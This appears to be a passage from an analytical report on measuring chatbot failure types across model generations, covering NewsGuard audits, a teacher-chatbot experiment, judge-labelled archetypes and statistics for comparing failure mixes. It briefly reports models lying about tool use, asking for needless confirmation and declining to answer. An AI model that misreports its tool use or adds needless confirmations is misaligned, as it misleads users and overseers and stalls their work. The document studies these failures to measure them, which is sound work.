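In NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report Finds that AI Models Spread Falsehoods* (2025), the total fell but the mix changed greatly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and counts a response as a failure if the chatbot repeats the claim or declines to answer. This failure rate fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% of responses to zero, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Repeated falsehoods therefore went from 37% of failures to all of them. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots gaining web search, no longer declining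 questions, and drawing on unreliable sites.

We can be more certain that refusals disappeared than that falsehoods doubled. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put repeated falsehoods at 20%, two points above August 2024, and the total failure rate at 25%, down from 40% in June. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, from a test with ten false claims. With so few claims, much of the change between audits may come from which ones NewsGuard chose.

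An experiment with teachers' chatbots gives firmer evidence that some failures can fall more than others. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that teachers had set up with written instructions. They then wrote additional instructions aimed at the six most common failures and asked 200 college students to try ten of the chatbots, half of them with the additions. All six failures became less common, but by very different amounts. The shares below, calculated from the published rates, are percentages of the six failures combined.

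| Failure | Rate without additions | Rate with additions | Share without | Share with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step the teacher required | 43.9% | 32.2% | 31% | 66% |
| Giving too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% | 28% | 16% |
| Asking several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% | 20% | 2% |
| Crossing limits the teacher had set | 12.1% | 5.0% | 9% | 10% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% | 7% | 4% |
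| Not explaining what the chatbot is for | 6.9% | 0.9% | 5% | 2% |

Skipped steps became about a quarter less common, but their share of all failures more than doubled. Another failure, giving away the answer too early, rose from 6.0% to 9.8% of conversations. Liu and colleagues suspect a trade-off, in which a chatbot that asks and explains less gets to the answer sooner. But with 100 conversations in each group, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

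The rates of different failures also change by different factors when a company replaces a whole model. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues track changed by a factor of at least 1.5. GPT-5.2 lied about tools 1.4 times as often as it asked for needless confirmation, and GPT-5.4 did so almost 12 times as often. These failures are much rarer and narrower than the archetypes, but their uneven changes make a truly constant mix in Future-2K look surprising.

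### How closely Future-2K can show a stable mix

A failure rate under 10% leaves fewer than 200 failures per model. If m is the number of failures and p is a type's share, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ m]

For a share of 30%, the margin of error is ±6.4 percentage points with 200 failures and ±7.3 with 150. Small shares are less certain relative to their size. If ten of 200 failures are of one type, its true share could be from about 3% to 9%.

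The mix of failures can look similar even when it has changed. Suppose a newer model fails on 9% of the prompts, producing 180 failures compared with 834 among the original responses, and one archetype's true share of failures rises from 30% to 40%. Failures with that archetype would have fallen by a factor of 3.5, and failures without it by a factor of 5.4. A standard comparison of the two shares would miss this difference about a quarter of the time.

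Agreement among the four newer models is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four answered the same prompts and the same judge graded their answers.

The single-turn format also limits which archetypes can appear. A death spiral needs several responses, and partial recoveries and contradictions are unlikely within a single response. The judge almost never assigns the mystery failure label. That leaves off-topic drift and the top three archetypes. If these four were ranked at random, a new model would have the same top three as the old one a quarter of the time. The actual chance is higher because off-topic drift was already rare in the original responses.

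### Why replayed failures are invisible

Failures in Future-2K are almost guaranteed to be invisible. The only user message in a replay was written before the newer model's response, so the transcript can't contain a reaction to it.

The three leading archetypes all depend on the user's silence, and in a replay the user is always silent. Any answer that leaves something out can therefore wrongly count as a walkaway.

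When no message follows an original response, a person received the answer and sent nothing more. No message follows the newer models' responses because the experiment stopped there, so the share of invisible failures in the replay can't show whether people would overlook those models' mistakes.

In the old logs, 50% of the failures in multi-turn conversations were invisible, compared with 79% overall. In their study of users' skill, Potts and Sudhof also found that failures became visible much more often as conversations grew longer. People may overlook more failures if newer models make subtler mistakes, or catch more if they themselves become more skeptical. A replay without users cannot be used to measure which effect is larger.

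Potts and Sudhof considered whether short conversations explain their results. In the first version of their paper, walkaways made up 5.9% of all failures and 6.9% of those in multi-turn conversations, so this archetype was not just a product of one-message transcripts. However, a failure counted as a walkaway in that version only if it had a specific tag for a user who had abandoned the conversation. The judge in the current version applies the walkaway label far more often, and the earlier check gives little evidence about whether one-message transcripts explain the additional cases.

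Newer logs offer some support for a stable mix. Potts and Sudhof report that the archetypes in their sample from May 2023 to July 2025 "qualitatively" match those in the older sample. These conversations had real users, and many had several turns. But the comparison is loose because it combines all 27 months instead of comparing early months with late ones. Also, more than a fifth of the transcripts, those up to October 2023, come from the older sample with their existing labels, so the comparison is partly between the old data and itself. A better test would compare only the multi-turn conversations from 2025 with those from 2023, after allowing for changes in users and tasks.

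Even a convincing match would apply mainly to typed conversations in English. Potts and Sudhof caution that their labels would need to be recalibrated for voice chatbots, for systems that handle images and for groups of AI agents.

### Four explanations for a similar mix

If the mix really is stable, there are several possible reasons, and they have different consequences for anyone trying to reduce the remaining failures.

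| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models are better at everything | All types fall by about the same factor, including narrow ones | Rates by type for many models of different ability |
| Failures come from how people and chatbots interact | The remaining failures cluster on unclear requests | Replaying the failed prompts with the missing details added |
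| The archetypes are too broad to show change | Narrow types change a lot while the archetypes do not | Sorting old and new failures with a more detailed scheme |
| The judge sorts whatever it flags in the same way | Another judge finds a different mix, and mistaken flags resemble real failures | Having people label the type of each failure |

General improvement is the simplest explanation. A model that knows more and follows instructions better should give fewer false, incomplete and off-target answers. But two models can have similar mixes by coincidence, so a convincing test needs many models. The WildChat-50M responses would suit this, since they come from dozens of models of different sizes.

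Potts and Sudhof favor the view that most failures come from interaction, in which people leave out details and chatbots guess instead of asking. That view does not by itself predict a constant mix. When Opus 4.6 classified the causes of old failures, it labeled a lack of capability as at least a substantial cause in 81% of the confidence traps and only 18% of the walkaways. If newer models had filled gaps in knowledge and skill but kept the old habits, confidence traps should have declined much faster than walkaways. This may have happened to some extent, because an archetype can lose a good part of its share and stay in the top three. The large fall in the total also shows that most of these failures could be avoided without people changing how they write their requests.

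Adding details to the failed prompts would test fairly directly whether unclear requests caused the failures. If a model fails on "write a speech for Saturday" but succeeds when the prompt says the speech is for a retirement party and should last three minutes, the unclear request was the problem. If it still fails, something else caused the failure.

The archetypes are broad enough to hide some change. A confidence trap can be a wrong opening time for a museum or an invented legal rule, so a newer model could stop making one kind of mistake while making more of the other. Some of the individual tags in Future-2K did change a lot. Off-topic drift disappeared, and malfunctions became more common. Grouping also hides differences in the teachers' chatbots, where Liu and colleagues place skipped steps, multiple questions and missing introductions in one "workflow" category. These failures fell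 by 56% in total, but by 27%, 96% and 87% when counted separately.

How the judge assigns tags may matter most. Between the two versions of the paper, the walkaway rose from 5.9% of failures to become the most common archetype, although both samples came from the same WildChat release. The mystery failure fell from the third most common invisible type to ten transcripts. Changing the judge model can have a similar effect. When Potts and Sudhof tried two other models on 2,000 transcripts under the first method, Opus 4.6 produced nearly the same mix as Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 tagged far more mystery failures.

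The mix therefore changed more when the method changed than when much newer models wrote the responses, as one would expect if the judge's instructions largely determine the mix. Mistaken flags also make up a larger share of the total as real failures become rarer. The judge could easily label these as walkaways, since that category fits almost any answer that seems incomplete.

More than one of these explanations can be true. General improvement probably explains much of the fall in the total. The single-turn format and the judge's instructions explain the similar mix at least as plausibly as any lasting feature of chatbots does.

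### Testing whether the mix changed

A proper test starts with each type's rate for both models. Liu and colleagues, for example, report the rate in each group, the relative reduction and a 95% interval. For skipped steps, the interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a fall of 21.7. This is good evidence of an improvement but weak evidence about its size, which readers could not tell from the 27% figure alone.

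For rare failures, the ratio of the two rates is more informative than the difference. If a type appears a times among the old responses and b times among the same number of new ones, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from

(b ÷ a) ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ a + 1 ÷ b)) to (b ÷ a) × e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ a + 1 ÷ b))

In the earlier example, 2,000 responses from the old model would contain about eight cases of dangerous advice. If the new model also has eight, the interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.4 to 2.7. That rules out a fivefold fall, but the true rate could still have halved or doubled.

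The formula doesn't work if the new model has no cases. Williams and colleagues therefore estimate a rate as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of responses. Zero cases in 2,000 responses then gives a rate of 0.025%. This keeps the ratio finite but adds no information about the true rate, which could still be about 0.15% for a type with no cases in 2,000 responses.

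Some serious problems are rarer than that. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in about one in 1,300 Claude conversations. At that rate, 2,000 conversations would contain one or two cases on average, and about a fifth of samples that size would contain none. A replay the size of Future-2K therefore has almost no power to show whether such cases are becoming more or less common.

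To compare two whole mixes, researchers can calculate a distance between them. One simple measure is

D = ½ × Σ |p_k,new − p_k,old|

D is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no types in common. Each failure must count under only one type, so the judge would have to choose a main archetype for each transcript.

Two samples will differ slightly even if the true mixes are the same. With 834 old failures, 180 new ones and four types that make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of failures, chance alone produces an average D of about 0.05. Researchers can allow for this by pooling all the failures, shuffling which model each one came from and recalculating D, then repeating the shuffle thousands of times. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the mix has probably changed. Copies of the same template should stay together in the shuffle.

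A large value from the shuffle would be evidence that the mix changed, but a small one doesn't prove stability, because the sample may be too small to show a change. To claim that a mix is stable, researchers should decide beforehand how much change would matter and then show that the interval excludes it. For example, suppose the failure rates are 41.7% and 9%, and researchers want to rule out a change of more than five percentage points in a type that makes up 30% of failures. They would need about 4,400 prompts, more than twice as many as in Future-2K, even if the two observed shares were identical.

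D also treats all failures as equally important. In the earlier example, the growth of dangerous advice from 1% to 5% of failures gives a D of only 0.04, less than the average that chance produced above. A severity-weighted rate solves this problem. If s_k is the harm that researchers assign to one failure of type k, then

H = Σ s_k × r_k

In the example where dangerous advice stays just as common, the overall failure rate falls by 80%. If an ordinary failure has a weight of 1, the weighted rate falls by 73% when dangerous advice has a weight of 10, but by only 40% when it has a weight of 100. Researchers can't determine the right weight from data, so they should publish results for several.

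The weights should apply to individual responses where possible, because severity varies within an archetype. Confidence traps, for example, include a made-up opening time that wastes an afternoon and a made-up dose that can injure someone. One rating that could help is "critical", which the first version of the paper by Potts and Sudhof applied to conversations where the chatbot gave a confidently wrong answer that could mislead the user. The contradiction unravel was fairly rare but had an unusually high proportion of critical cases, so its share of failures understates its importance.

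### Choosing what to fix

A developer can reasonably keep using the archetypes to find failures in a newer model, since it still produces failures that fit them. But it would be wise to change the instruction that tells the judge to avoid the "mystery failure" label. A judge told to choose any existing type that partly fits will tend to classify a new kind of failure as an old one. For example, none of the eight archetypes describes calculator hacking well.

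Although the walkaway is the most common archetype, users of the new model may not leave unhappy more often than they receive false information. Finding out would take real conversations, and preferably some users' own accounts. It also makes sense to keep looking for failures that nobody complains about, given the 50% figure from multi-turn conversations, which is more informative than the invisible failures in the replay.

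Each failure type's share of all failures is a poor guide to priorities because it leaves out severity and how much a fix would help. Severe failures need their own targets, expressed as a maximum rate among all conversations, and their own larger samples. For ordinary failures, the expected benefit of a fix is the failure type's rate multiplied by the fraction of those failures the fix would remove. In the experiment with teachers' chatbots, skipped steps were the most common problem, but the additional instructions removed only about 12 cases per 100 conversations, compared with 32 cases of information overload, which had initially been slightly less common.
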